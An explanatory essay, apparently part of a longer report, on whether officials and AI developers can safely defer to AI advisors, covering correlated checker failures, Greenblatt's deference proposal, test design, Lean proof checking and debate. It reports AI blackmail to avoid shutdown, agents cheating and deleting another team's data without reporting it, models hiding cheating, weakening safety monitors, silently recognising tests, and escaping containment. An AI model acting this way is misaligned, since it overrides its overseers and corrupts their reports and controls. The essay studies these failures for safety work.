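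Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, offer a way to look for models that make different mistakes without seeing inside them. They measured how much one model's writing helped a file compressor shrink another's, since texts with common patterns compress better together. Among 38 models, the least similar pairs still shared more mistakes than chance would produce, but the excess was about half that of the most similar pairs.

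Using a different kind of model may not help much. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) studied decision models, which give a probability for each permitted answer and write no text. When one decision model, Jev, was confidently wrong, recent language models repeated its error 96 per cent of the time, compared with about 50 per cent if the errors had been independent. The other decision model they tested was an adapted language model, so a model with a different output format may still judge the way language models do. Human programmers also made many of the same mistakes when they wrote the same program separately in the Knight–Leveson experiment, and *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) reports the same of AI agents.

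People's mistakes overlap less with an AI model's than another model's do, and people sometimes notice things that models overlook. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people caught AI systems steering a conversation towards personal details, such as a researcher's email address, when the AI judge did not. But a person also has to be accurate to be a useful second check. If the person misses 20 per cent of threats and the AI model misses 10 per cent, with a correlation of 0.41 between their misses, about 6.9 per cent of threats are missed by both. That is slightly worse than adding a second AI model whose misses have a correlation of 0.6 with the first's.

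People also become less independent once they see the AI's answers. In Shi and colleagues' study, groups of three people working alone correctly answered 37 per cent of the questions that Claude Sonnet got wrong, compared with 21 per cent for groups that first saw Sonnet's suggestions. The two conditions may have differed in other ways, but the result supports having people record their own judgment before they see the AI's. Even then, someone has to decide which answer to accept when the person and the model disagree. Always choosing correctly would have raised accuracy from 65 to 78 per cent, but none of the methods that Shi and colleagues tried was consistently better than relying on whichever source was more accurate.

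Sensors that use no AI could be even more independent. An electricity meter at a data centre is not trained on internet data, and it could reveal an attack in preparation by recording a sudden rise in power use. Suppose the meter misses 30 per cent of such threats, for reasons unrelated to the AI checker's mistakes. If the checker misses 10 per cent, both miss the same threat in 3 per cent of cases (0.1 × 0.3). That is less than half the share that two similar AI models miss, although the meter is a much worse detector than the checker. This advantage disappears if the rival can alter the readings, or if officials see them only in the advisor's summary. Meter readings also cannot show whether a peace proposal is sincere.

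### Using a similar advisor to predict a rival

An advisor that reasons like a rival system may be better at predicting what the rival will do. If it tends to make the same mistakes as the rival, it is a poor safeguard for checking decisions, but it could help officials predict the rival's next mistake.

The evidence that models have a general advantage in predicting themselves is weak. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) trained models to predict their own behaviour and that of other models. They were not consistently better at predicting themselves, and a stronger Qwen model sometimes predicted a Llama model better than the Llama model did. An advisor's ability may therefore matter more than its resemblance to the rival.

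Officials could use one system to predict the rival and a different one to check plans. The best predictor might be a copy of the rival's model, if they could get one. In Payne's simulated crises, running a copy several times in the same position with the same deadline might have shown Claude and Gemini that GPT-5.2 would escalate. A real rival would be harder to copy, because its behaviour would also depend on instructions and private information officials did not have.

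## AI developers' plans to let AI systems run safety research

Several checkers with the same blind spots are a poor substitute for one advisor that people have good reason to trust. AI developers may need such an advisor before any government does, because they face their own delegation trap. They compete with other developers, and the leader's window is its head start over the next company, which may last weeks or months. According to the blog Planned Obsolescence, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have stayed within a few months of each other for the past couple of years. Once AI greatly speeds up AI research, the same few months could put the leader far ahead in capability. A tighter race would also leave less time for alignment work.

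The leader could use its head start to make its next systems safe, but human researchers might not finish in time. In *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* (2026), Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety group Redwood Research, discusses an alternative in which the developer hands safety research, along with most other decisions about AI risk, to AI systems it has already tested. This is the most developed version of the reply that people can rely on a trusted advisor. It accepts premise 4, that people cannot check most of the work, and tries to show that they could still have good grounds for trust.

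### What a developer would hand over

Greenblatt expects that not deferring to AI systems will become uncompetitive, and eventually infeasible, for more and more decisions. AI systems no smarter than the best human experts might still work more than 30 times faster. At 30 times human speed, a system does 30 weeks of human work in one week, but a person might need another 30 weeks to check it. A rival that skips the review gets far ahead, as in hyperwar.

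What Greenblatt calls "deferring" goes beyond acting on advice that people cannot check, because the developer would delegate execution as well as analysis and recommendation. The AI systems would do virtually all the work of developing their successors, deal with outside dangers such as rival projects and terrorists, and make the strategic decisions. People would keep the power to correct the systems or shut them down, and would decide long-run questions such as how to govern the Earth. As in the strategy-stealing argument, the systems would gather influence and later return it to people.

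In full deference, people trust the AI systems with everything and could not stop them if they turned out to be badly misaligned. Both conditions can be met to varying degrees, so deference can also be partial. A developer might let AI systems run alignment research while people still make the strategic choices, or defer only on certain tasks. Greenblatt expects partial deference to matter well before full deference. But he thinks the developer should move to full deference once the systems are good enough, because human work would soon hold them back.

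### Trusted systems that build better successors

The first systems would not have to be perfect if they reliably improved the next ones. Greenblatt says a system is in the "basin of good deference" if it is aligned, wise and competent enough to make its successors more so without causing a catastrophe.

The outcome depends heavily on the starting point. If each generation of AI systems has 20 per cent fewer faults than the one before, about 11 per cent of the original number remain after ten generations. If each has 20 per cent more, there are about six times as many as at the start. Over one or two generations, people might not be able to tell whether faults were decreasing or increasing.

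Greenblatt is fairly confident that something like the basin exists, but unsure how it works or how hard it is to reach. Making a successor more trustworthy is itself open-ended work that people cannot check well. If there is no basin, he thinks people could defer to AI systems on other tasks, but not on deciding how far to trust the next generation.

*Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* (Engels and Nanda, 2026), from Google DeepMind, traces one model's tendency to blackmail people in a contrived test largely to the "teacher" model that wrote its training answers. For some small sets of prompts, having a different teacher write the answers removed the tendency, but dropping the prompts altogether did not. Engels and Nanda add that developers can pass on a behaviour more easily once a teacher has it. That would help a developer if its first system was sound but harm it if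 that system was flawed.

### Choosing the weakest system that can do the work

Greenblatt wants developers to defer to AI systems that are only slightly more capable than they need to be to automate safety research and strategy. Weaker systems are less likely to be schemers, which pretend to be aligned while pursuing their own goals. They are also easier to oversee and would have more trouble seizing power.

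Greenblatt argues that a more capable system would not finish much sooner, because human preparation will take up most of the time. Suppose people need 13 weeks to prepare the handover, and the system then has to do work that would take people a year. A system 20 times faster than people would finish after 15.6 weeks, and one 500 times faster after 13.1 weeks, a saving of 16 per cent. But if the work would take people ten years, the slower system would need six months for it and the faster one about a week, so the argument depends on how much work there is. The weaker system could also study whether to hand over to a stronger one, and would have far more working time to do so than people would.

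A suitably weak system may not exist. If the work requires learning from limited data as efficiently as the best human experts, a system with that ability could become vastly superhuman by training on much more data than any person sees. Greenblatt tentatively thinks the work doesn't require such efficiency, but says the possibility makes his proposal less attractive.

### The odds with a month's lead

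Keeping each generation trustworthy takes work beyond making it more capable. Greenblatt compares the two amounts of effort and calls the extra work a tax. He thinks it could be negligible or, at some stages, ten times the effort spent on capability. The systems could also buy time, for example by coordinating with foreign competitors or sabotaging them. In a simple model,

lead left after n steps = L − n × (k × T − B)

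where L is the lead at the handover, T is the time each step in capability takes, k is the extra work as a multiple of that time, and B is the time the systems buy at each step. The model assumes that a rival takes the same steps at the same speed and skips the extra work. With a lead of 30 days, steps of 20 days and k at one half, the leader loses 10 days per step and its lead is gone after three. If the systems can buy 10 days per step, it keeps its lead. If k is 10 and they buy no time, it falls behind during the first step.

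Greenblatt tentatively guesses that AI systems would have a better than 90 per cent chance of managing the risks with about a month's lead. He assumes a good initial system and sets aside the problem of ensuring that it is not scheming. A developer might be 80 per cent confident that its system is not scheming and 70 per cent confident that, if it is not, it is good enough in other ways. The overall chance of success would then be about 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.9, or 50 per cent, counting every other case as a failure.

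He writes that a rushed handover poses "huge risks" and that buying more time for safety work, perhaps through an agreed slowdown, would be "highly preferable". He thinks rushing the handover is probably the best strategy only when people cannot get that time.

### Testing for work that nobody can check

The developer has to judge a system on work that people can check and then trust it with work that they cannot. Greenblatt suggests several ways to narrow the gap:

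- Keep a field that people already understand, such as string theory, out of the training data, and see whether the system makes sound progress in it.
- Ask the system to reproduce findings from unpublished research on AI risk.
- Ask a system that has never trained on forecasting to predict events whose outcomes the testers know.
- Train some copies with poor feedback on short tasks, then see how they behave on longer tasks that careful reviewers can still check.

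The last test may be the most informative. If copies that learned from careless reviewers behave as well as those that learned from careful ones, good behaviour does not depend much on the quality of supervision and may continue on tasks that no reviewer could follow. If the copies with careless reviewers behave noticeably worse, the system has probably learned to satisfy its reviewers rather than to do good work.

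The length of the work is a smaller problem. If the systems are to work for five months at 50 times human speed, a one-month trial would cover about four years of human work. But judging four years of conceptual research could take people many months or even years. Greenblatt expects tests to help developers improve their systems but not to provide high assurance. He thinks testing would probably be "a huge mess" if a developer had only a few months, and much easier with a few years.

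A system may also behave differently when the stakes are real. *Giving AIs safe motivations* (Carlsmith, 2025) uses the term "dangerous inputs" for situations in which an AI system could succeed in going rogue. Developers cannot fully test a system's behavior in these situations without taking the risk they want to measure. A commenter on a similar proposal, *How might we safely pass the buck to AI*, imagined a system that does six-month tasks safely but plans to defect when people ask it to create its successor. Such a system could pass all four of Greenblatt's tests, though the commenter hoped that researchers might detect the thought of defecting.

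### Research that AI systems already do

AI systems can already carry out whole safety research projects when the results can be checked automatically. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) describe how they used Claude Opus 4.8 to build automated researchers during a fellowship programme run by Anthropic. Each automated researcher worked on one known fault, such as deception or flattery. It searched the literature, proposed a training method, trained a model for about half an hour and tried to improve the model's scores on safety tests.

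Across ten faults, the AI systems' best methods significantly reduced the problem. They also worked on a test that wasn't used to develop them and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Twenty-eight experienced people who had up to eight hours to develop methods for the same tests did worse. Starting the AI systems from human ideas did not improve their results. Eight hours is short for a research project, so people might do better with more time, but a developer in a hurry could not give them much more. The study covers one kind of research and doesn't measure AI's share of all research at Anthropic.

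Chen and colleagues chose these faults partly because a test can show whether a fix works, without relying on fallible human judgment. They cite an argument that automated researchers can be dangerous on tasks where people judge the work poorly and miss errors. Four Signals' *Anthropic’s Claude fixed all 10 alignment failures* (2026) reports that the system tried to cheat 2.4 per cent of the time, even when its work was checked by tests.

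An anecdote from Lundqvist (2026), in *Ryan Lundqvist's Shortform*, shows how an AI system can spoil an experiment without anyone noticing at first. Lundqvist wanted to know whether training on invented documents could make a model accept correction even in extreme cases, and had Claude Opus 5.5 write the prompts for generating them. Claude added a clause allowing a model to refuse to carry out a change it found abhorrent. The experiment then failed because the model never consented to objectionable retraining, although the same technique had worked for other unintuitive beliefs. Claude acknowledged adding the clause only after Lundqvist pressed it about the result, and said it had probably copied the idea. This may have been an innocent slip, and Lundqvist calls the evidence "highly anecdotal", but someone who read only the final result would have concluded that the technique doesn't work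 for this belief.

### Whether good behaviour carries over to new situations

Deferring to AI systems requires them to behave well in situations far from those they were trained in. Two statements from Anthropic in 2026 point in different directions on whether they will. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes work on a problem found across the industry, in which models sometimes took drastic actions in fictional dilemmas, such as blackmailing engineers to avoid a shutdown. Training older Claude models to give people good advice about ethical dilemmas cut this behaviour to about zero on one test. Training on documents about Claude's principles and stories about well-behaved AI systems cut it to less than a third, although neither the documents nor the stories resembled the test.

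Seven months later, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models, was less hopeful. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), he writes that alignment training often generalises poorly and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

Both claims can be right, because Kutasov and colleagues showed that some training carries over to some new situations, while Lindsey was describing what often happens. Kutasov and colleagues also found that training on cases like the test improved the test score but not the results of separate audits. A developer who looked only at the score would have thought the model safer than it was. Lindsey's statement matters more for deference, because running safety research for months differs far more from any training exercise than one fictional dilemma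 does from another.

In *Training for Alignment*, the economists Gao and Wolitzky (2026) use a formal model to study when training carries over to situations it did not cover. A developer prescribes behaviour in some situations, the AI system adjusts its preferences in response, and it then follows those preferences everywhere else. The developer often does best by over-correcting. For example, it might train an overconfident system to understate its confidence in cases that people can check, so that its confidence is about right in cases they can't. But if the developer does not know which preferences are possible and plans for bad ones, it may do better to under-correct or not to train at all. In that case, a system whose preferences are easier to change can also be worse for the developer, which complicates plans that rely on AI systems to reshape their successors.

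### Cheating rates from 0.8 to 62.8 per cent

The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, published by the AI security company Gray Swan, measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks in 25 scenarios. The rates for the Claude models, Grok and Gemini 3.8 Flash come from InternetUA's news report *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

| Model | Developer | Runs in which the agent cheated |
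|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8 per cent |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1 per cent |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1 per cent each |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0 per cent |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6 per cent |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9 per cent |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8 per cent |

Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes an agent that had to free up space in a shared store. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting the deletion.

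The range shows that frequent cheating is avoidable and that the choice of model matters a great deal. But even a low rate can make some cheating likely over a long project. If each task carries an independent 0.8 per cent chance of cheating, the chance of at least one case in 100 tasks is about 55 per cent. A developer could tolerate that if each case did little harm or another system caught it. The rates also include only cheating that Gray Swan could detect, whereas developers would be deferring to AI systems on work where people might not recognise cheating.

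People also cannot rely on asking a model whether it cheated. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that when the UK AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks, all five cheated and most would not admit it. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that some of its agents had weakened the company's safety monitoring.

In November 2026, Christiano pointed to a likely cause: training that rewards high scores, since a model can sometimes score well by fooling the grader instead of doing what people want. InternetUA describes an Anthropic study from August in which models that had learned to cheat in training went on to misbehave in worse ways. If developers can identify the cause, they may be able to change the training. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic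 and Redwood, presents a way to measure which training pressures make such traits more common.

### Models that recognise a test

A good test result is weaker evidence if the model suspected it was being tested. The UK AI Security Institute has reported such suspicions, and models do not always mention them. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) presents a method in which one copy of a model is trained to describe the model's internal activity in words and another is trained to reconstruct the activity from the description. The better the reconstruction, the more information the description must contain. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, this method revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but did not say so.

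Passing a test is less informative when the model recognises that it is being tested. Recognising the test is not evidence of bad intentions, since the model may behave in the same way outside it. Suppose that 10 per cent of candidate systems are untrustworthy and that trustworthy ones always pass. If an untrustworthy system passes 20 per cent of the time, only about 2 per cent of the systems that pass are untrustworthy. If it usually recognises the test and passes 95 per cent of the time, the figure is about 9.5 per cent, barely below the 10 per cent expected without a test.

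Developers can also read a model's written reasoning, but this is becoming less reliable. Lindsey writes that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI has reported a decline in how well people can monitor GPT-6 Astra's reasoning. Tools that inspect a model's internal activity are therefore more important, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did not directly train theirs to give truthful descriptions, and they used other methods to confirm its findings.

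In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger, writing as evhub (2025), considers most current models "pretty well aligned" but remains very worried about future ones. These views are consistent, because a model can be trustworthy enough for a day's programming that tests will check but not for months of research that nobody can check.

### What people would still decide

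People would choose which system to trust, which tests it had to pass and when to hand over. Greenblatt describes an "indifference point" at which the developer's best guess is that handing over is no worse than the alternatives. That point changes as time runs out. If handing over carries a 30 per cent risk of disaster and waiting carries 10 per cent, the developer should wait. If a rival then catches up and the risk of waiting rises to 40 per cent, the same system becomes acceptable even though it is no safer. Greenblatt says that handing over at the indifference point might eventually be extremely risky.

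The decision would also be hard to reverse. Part of the systems' job would be to keep reassessing the arrangement and to bring people back if that seemed best. But if the systems are better than people at this work and nobody can slow events down, Greenblatt thinks letting them attempt repairs would be better than halting, even when things are going wrong. In that case, people would have to make most of their independent judgments before the handover. A developer could set its conditions for trusting a system while it still had a comfortable lead, and ask outside experts to check whether the system met them.

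## Computer-checked proofs and other narrow aids

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He found it with the company's AI model Claude. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. Reading it at a line a second, without sleep, would take a person more than six months. But by the next day the maintainers of Lean and its mathematics library had certified it as correct (Lean and Mathlib communities, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

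Nobody had to decide whether Claude was trustworthy, the question that makes it so difficult to rely on general-purpose advisors. The certification is therefore the clearest exception to premise 4, that people cannot check most of an advisor's work in time. Lean's checker is a verification-only aid, a tool that checks a stated claim or plan and proposes none of its own. How much it helps against the delegation trap depends on how much strategic advice people can put in a form that such a tool can check.

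### How a program checks a proof nobody has read

The hypothesis itself takes only a few lines of Lean. It concerns the numbers at which a certain function, the zeta function, equals zero. Leaving aside −2, −4, −6 and so on, and the number 1, where the function has no finite value, every such number must have a real part of exactly one half. A check of the proof has five steps:

1. People write down the statement. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, published a formal version of the hypothesis 16 months before anyone had a proof.
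2. The AI system writes its proof as code, which Lean expands into a long record of elementary steps.
3. A small program called the kernel goes through the record. Each step has to follow from definitions, axioms or earlier steps by fixed rules. If the record has established "A" and "if A then B", the kernel accepts B but would reject C.
4. A command lists every axiom the proof relies on. If the author skipped a step, the gap appears in this list as an extra axiom.
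5. A comparison tool confirms that the finished theorem matches the original statement, which people keep in a separate file.

*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports that all 175,187 files passed and that the theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. A second, independently written kernel also found no errors. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) gives the second kernel's running time as about 28 minutes on a large computer, and a third kernel's as just over three minutes.

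Rubinstein and Sutherland both used Claude to run their checks, but they published what others need to repeat the work, and dozens of people reported that the code compiled correctly for them too. Using Claude would be a weakness if nobody else had looked.

The method works even if the AI system is trying to cheat. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* classes unreviewed AI-generated proofs as potentially malicious and recommends checking them with the comparison tool. The kernel's result doesn't depend on whether Claude found the proof by brilliant reasoning or by blind trial and error.

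### What people still have to trust

The kernel is a program, so it can have bugs. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem, and Lean's kernel accepted it. De Moura (2026), who created Lean, explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that the proof exploited a missing check. The proof also passed an outdated version of the main independent kernel, because of an unrelated bug in that version. De Moura and his colleagues had a fix ready an hour after receiving the report.

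Lean's maintainers have since added kernels that come with their own proofs of correctness. De Moura's *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026) describes how Claude wrote the first, con-leche, and proved it consistent under close human supervision. The official kernel checked Claude's proof, which makes the process less circular than if Claude had checked its own work. Relying on the result still requires trusting the compiler and the consistency of set theory. Breitner (*Riemann con leche*, 2026), who supervised the work, had not yet seen an AI agent exploit a kernel bug without someone asking it to.

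A formal statement that doesn't match the intended theorem is a more common danger than a faulty kernel. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false, because it allows all the numbers to be zero. That error is harmless, since nobody can prove a false statement. A statement that is true but weaker than intended is worse, because the check succeeds and readers think the stronger result has been proved. Of 290 theorems that OpenAI released with Lean code in October 2026, about 38 came with code that did not state the paper's main result.

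Definitions can also hide errors. The Riemann statement uses definitions that experts had vetted, but a recent formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups depends on about 5,600 lines of crucial definitions. According to Xena's post, its writer had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the most intricate ones carefully.

Finally, a computer-checked proof can be valid even if the explanation that accompanies it is wrong. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, argue that the Lean proof OpenAI published for a result in fluid dynamics does not correspond to its written proof. An AI advisor could likewise give officials a valid proof with a readable but inaccurate summary.

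The Riemann proof has no such mismatch, because the code is the proof. But people do not yet understand it well. Five days after the release, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic posted a version of about 76,000 lines, less than 0.5% of the original length. Rubinstein's guide for human readers is a 265-page draft that still depends on thirteen unproved hypotheses. Mathematicians can evaluate the proof with near certainty before they can explain why it works, so evaluating something without understanding it does not always mean deferring.

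### Dividing a strategic recommendation

Checking is much harder outside mathematics. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik, 2026) contrasts mathematics, where testing a candidate solution costs almost nothing, with biomedicine, where each test is slow, expensive and only partly informative. Strategy is harder still to check, because a government usually cannot run the same crisis twice.

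But a strategic recommendation contains many claims, and some resemble mathematics. Suppose an AI advisor proposes a 30-day truce between two rival AI systems. Each would keep its data centre below 100 megawatts, and an automatic switch would cut the power if a meter recorded more. The advisor says that preparing an attack takes at least 120 gigawatt-hours of computing, so neither system could finish before the truce ended.

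| Claim | Available check | What the check leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A data centre under the limit uses at most 72 gigawatt-hours in 30 days | Arithmetic: 100 megawatts × 720 hours | Nothing |
| Both data centres stayed under the limit last week | A program compares 10,080 one-minute readings from each meter with the limit | Whether the meters are accurate and whether either system has a second data centre |
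| The switch cuts the power whenever the meter reads too high | A formal proof about the switch's software | Whether the equipment does what the software tells it to |
| An attack needs at least 120 gigawatt-hours | Comparison with known attacks | Whether a cheaper method exists |
| Both systems will keep to the truce | Their past conduct | Whether one is waiting for a better moment |
| A month of peace is worth leaving both systems in place | None | What people want |

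A proof checker can also connect these claims. It can confirm that if an attack needs 120 gigawatt-hours, each system has only one data centre and the meters are accurate, then neither system can finish an attack during the truce. Officials then have to judge three assumptions, none of which they can leave to the checker, instead of a long chain of reasoning. If an attack needs only 60 gigawatt-hours, a system could prepare one in 25 days without breaking the limit, and every mechanical check would still succeed.

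Even partial checking could save a lot of time. In the earlier example, ten analysts had 300 options to check, and each option took two hours of one analyst's time. If mechanical tests cut that to 24 minutes, the analysts could check all 300 in 12 hours. In the 72-minute window, they could check 30 instead of six at most. These figures are probably optimistic, because people would still have to check the claims that need the most thought.

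AI has also greatly reduced the work of preparing formal proofs. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, took 20 work-years (Hales, 2026, *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*). In 2026 Anthropic's AI formalised Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. Proofs about software used to be just as laborious. The engineers of seL4, the secure core of an operating system, spent about ten times as long on proofs as on designing and writing the program, according to Langley (2026, *We have proof automation now*). Langley expects language models to take over much of that work. A government could now commission proofs it would once have considered too expensive, for its switches, voting procedures and communication links.

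### Delegating only what someone can verify

Tomašev and colleagues propose a rule, contract-first decomposition, that would turn this division into a procedure. A person or system delegates a task only if its outcome can be verified precisely. If a task is too subjective, costly or complex to check, the delegator splits it into smaller tasks until each one suits an available test, such as a formal proof or an automatic software test. Tasks whose results are easy to check can go to an untrusted AI system. The rest require a trusted system or expensive oversight.

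The rule works well for the truce's arithmetic, meter readings and switch, but not for judging whether the rivals will keep their word. Officials could split that question into whether each system benefits from peace, whether it believes the other will comply, and whether it expects to be stronger in a month. But these are also predictions, and no test can settle them in the time available. Tomašev and colleagues recognise that subjective tasks need people to specify what they value. Strictly applied, their rule would let officials delegate the parts that can be checked, but not the judgment that connects them.

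Splitting a task can also hide a fault in the whole. A truce might limit power use correctly and have a perfect switch, yet give one system a month to recruit human allies. Every part would pass because nobody had written a test for recruitment. Officials would do better to use the rule to decide which parts an untrusted system can handle, and to spend some of the time it saves examining the complete plan.

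### Bounded services and an AI system without goals

Some proposals would let AI systems do more than check, without giving one system the whole job. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer Eric Drexler argued that advanced AI could consist of many separate services, each carrying out a limited task with limited resources and time. For the truce, one service might translate the rivals' messages, a second estimate their power use, and a third search the draft for loopholes. None would need to pursue the government's interests over months, so none would need the broad authority that makes a misaligned advisor dangerous.

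If people connect the services themselves, they remain the slow part of the process. An AI system that coordinates the services for them may acquire much of the influence that separating the services was meant to prevent. It is safest when it follows a fixed sequence that people wrote beforehand, but then it cannot adapt to an unexpected offer.

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Bengio, Cohen and colleagues propose a "Scientist AI" with broad knowledge but no goals in the world. One part would generate theories that explain the available data. The other would answer questions by estimating the probability of each answer, given those theories and the uncertainty about which are right. They expect more computing power to bring these estimates closer to the single best answer, but cite evidence that today's systems can become more deceptive as they grow.

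The Scientist AI could help people do research, but it could also serve as a guardrail on an AI agent. Before the agent acted, the Scientist AI would estimate the probability of harm and block the action if the risk exceeded a limit that people had set. Suppose the limit for the risk of blacking out a hospital is 1 per cent, and the Scientist AI estimates that cutting off a data centre carries a 3 per cent risk of doing so. The guardrail would stop the agent. In a crisis, however, doing nothing might carry a 10 per cent risk of something worse. A guardrail that examines only proposed actions would miss that, so officials would also need estimates for inaction.

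Recent incidents have made the idea more attractive. Bengio's *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (September 2026) describes agents that escaped containment to cheat on tasks and coordinated towards goals nobody had given them. He launched LawZero, the Montreal organisation developing the Scientist AI, in June 2025 with $40 million from donors, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*. Digital Journal's *Yoshua Bengio's answer to AI you can't govern is another AI* (2026) reports that by July 2026 LawZero had a formal safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe, for a version that would watch other companies' models and block their actions. In November, Be Giant still described the system as under construction. Even a sound safety case would not show that the system's forecasts about a contest between AI systems were accurate.

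### Debates before a weaker judge

When no program can check a claim, AI systems might help people judge it by arguing with each other. *AI safety via debate* (2018), by Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, proposes having two systems defend opposite answers and point out flaws in each other's case, with a less capable judge picking the winner. The hope is that maintaining a lie is harder than exposing one.

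Experiments give the idea qualified support. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Julian Michael and colleagues, 2023), people argued about the contents of stories that the judges could not read in full. Judges chose the right answer 84 per cent of the time after a debate and 74 per cent after hearing from one expert, who might be arguing for the wrong side. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Akbir Khan and colleagues, 2024) used AI debaters. Human judges were right 88 per cent of the time with debate and 60 per cent without help. Weaker AI judges improved from 48 to 76 per cent.

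The debaters in both experiments could quote the story, and software marked the genuine quotations. Judges could therefore check part of the evidence with a tool that only verifies, which may explain some of the success. In 2022, Alicia Parrish and colleagues found that a single round of opposing arguments, also with quotations, did not help people answer such questions, so the chance to reply probably matters too.

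Debate has been less helpful when the debaters have no information that the judge lacks. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), Zachary Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind found that debate worked better than a single AI consultant on every kind of task they tried. It also worked better than letting the judge answer alone on reading tasks where the judge could not see the text, but results on other tasks were mixed. A debate might therefore help officials establish what a rival's messages say, but it may be less help in predicting whether the rival will keep a truce, because debaters have no text to quote that would settle the question.

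A large gap in ability may also be a problem. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025), by Joshua Engels, David Baek and colleagues, estimated that weaker systems could successfully oversee one 400 Elo points stronger about 52 per cent of the time in a debate game, but only 9 per cent of the time in a war game. Dishonest debaters can also build arguments so complicated that nobody can find the flaw. In 2025, Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed new debate rules to prevent this and proved that honest debaters can succeed under certain assumptions. Nobody knows whether a dispute about an opponent's intentions would satisfy those assumptions.

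### Whether agents will displace narrow tools

The writer Gwern Branwen argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that tools which only inform people will lose to agents that act. He argued that agents have an economic advantage because they do not have to wait for a person to approve each step. He also expected them to be more intelligent because they can choose which data to collect, which experiments to run and which calculations deserve more time. On this view, a government that used only bounded services would fall behind a rival with an agent, even if its officials decided instantly.

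Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the leading companies are increasingly focused on agents, which is what Gwern predicted. Drexler replied that developers can automate even AI research with a collection of services, so they don't need one general agent to make fast progress. He may be right, but developers would still have a commercial incentive to let the collection run itself.

Aids that only verify work avoid much of this competition because they are not meant to replace agents. Lean's kernel could never have discovered the Riemann proof, but it let people accept the work of a far more capable system after minutes or hours of computing. People who rely on such aids are at a competitive disadvantage when they have to reject plans that they cannot verify, such as a better strategy that rests on an agent's hunches about its opponent.

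### Choosing what to check before the window opens

Deciding what to verify takes judgment, and an AI advisor that made this decision would have agenda control over the checks. For example, a switch that is permanently off satisfies the requirement that it cut the power whenever the meter reads too high. The engineers must also think to require that the power stay on at all other times. An advisor that wrote its own requirements could leave such a gap by accident or on purpose.

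People can make many of these choices in advance. Loeffler and Stoll wrote their statement before any proof existed, so they could not have tailored it to Claude's result. Officials could similarly write down in quiet times which networks no plan may cut off, what counts as a breach of a truce and which evidence a claim of attack must include. During a window, they would compare each plan with those requirements. They would still have to improvise when a plan raised a question nobody had foreseen.

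Preparation also reduces the problem of speed. Eleven days was extraordinarily fast for Fermat's Last Theorem but would be too slow for a 12-hour window. Xena's post reports that its author ran out of memory when he tried to compile that proof and had to borrow a machine with 96 processor cores. Even the short version of the Riemann proof took five hours to pass all six available kernels on Rubinstein's cluster. A government should therefore have its switch proved correct and its checking programs installed before it needs them. Comparing two weeks of one-minute meter readings with a limit then takes less than a second. Tomašev and colleagues likewise expect urgent situations to need responses planned beforehand.

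### Forecasts that cause what they predict

A system that only makes predictions can still steer the people who use it. Suppose that a government mobilises if it hears that an attack is likely, and that mobilising provokes the rival. A forecast of 95 per cent then leads to an attack 95 per cent of the time, while a forecast of 10 per cent keeps everyone calm and leads to an attack 10 per cent of the time. Both forecasts are accurate. But a standard measure of forecasting error, the squared difference between forecast and outcome, averages

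p × (1 − p)

for an accurate forecast of p. That is 0.0475 for the alarming forecast and 0.09 for the calm one. A system rewarded for accuracy after officials had seen its forecasts could learn to give the one that starts the war, without any hostile intention.

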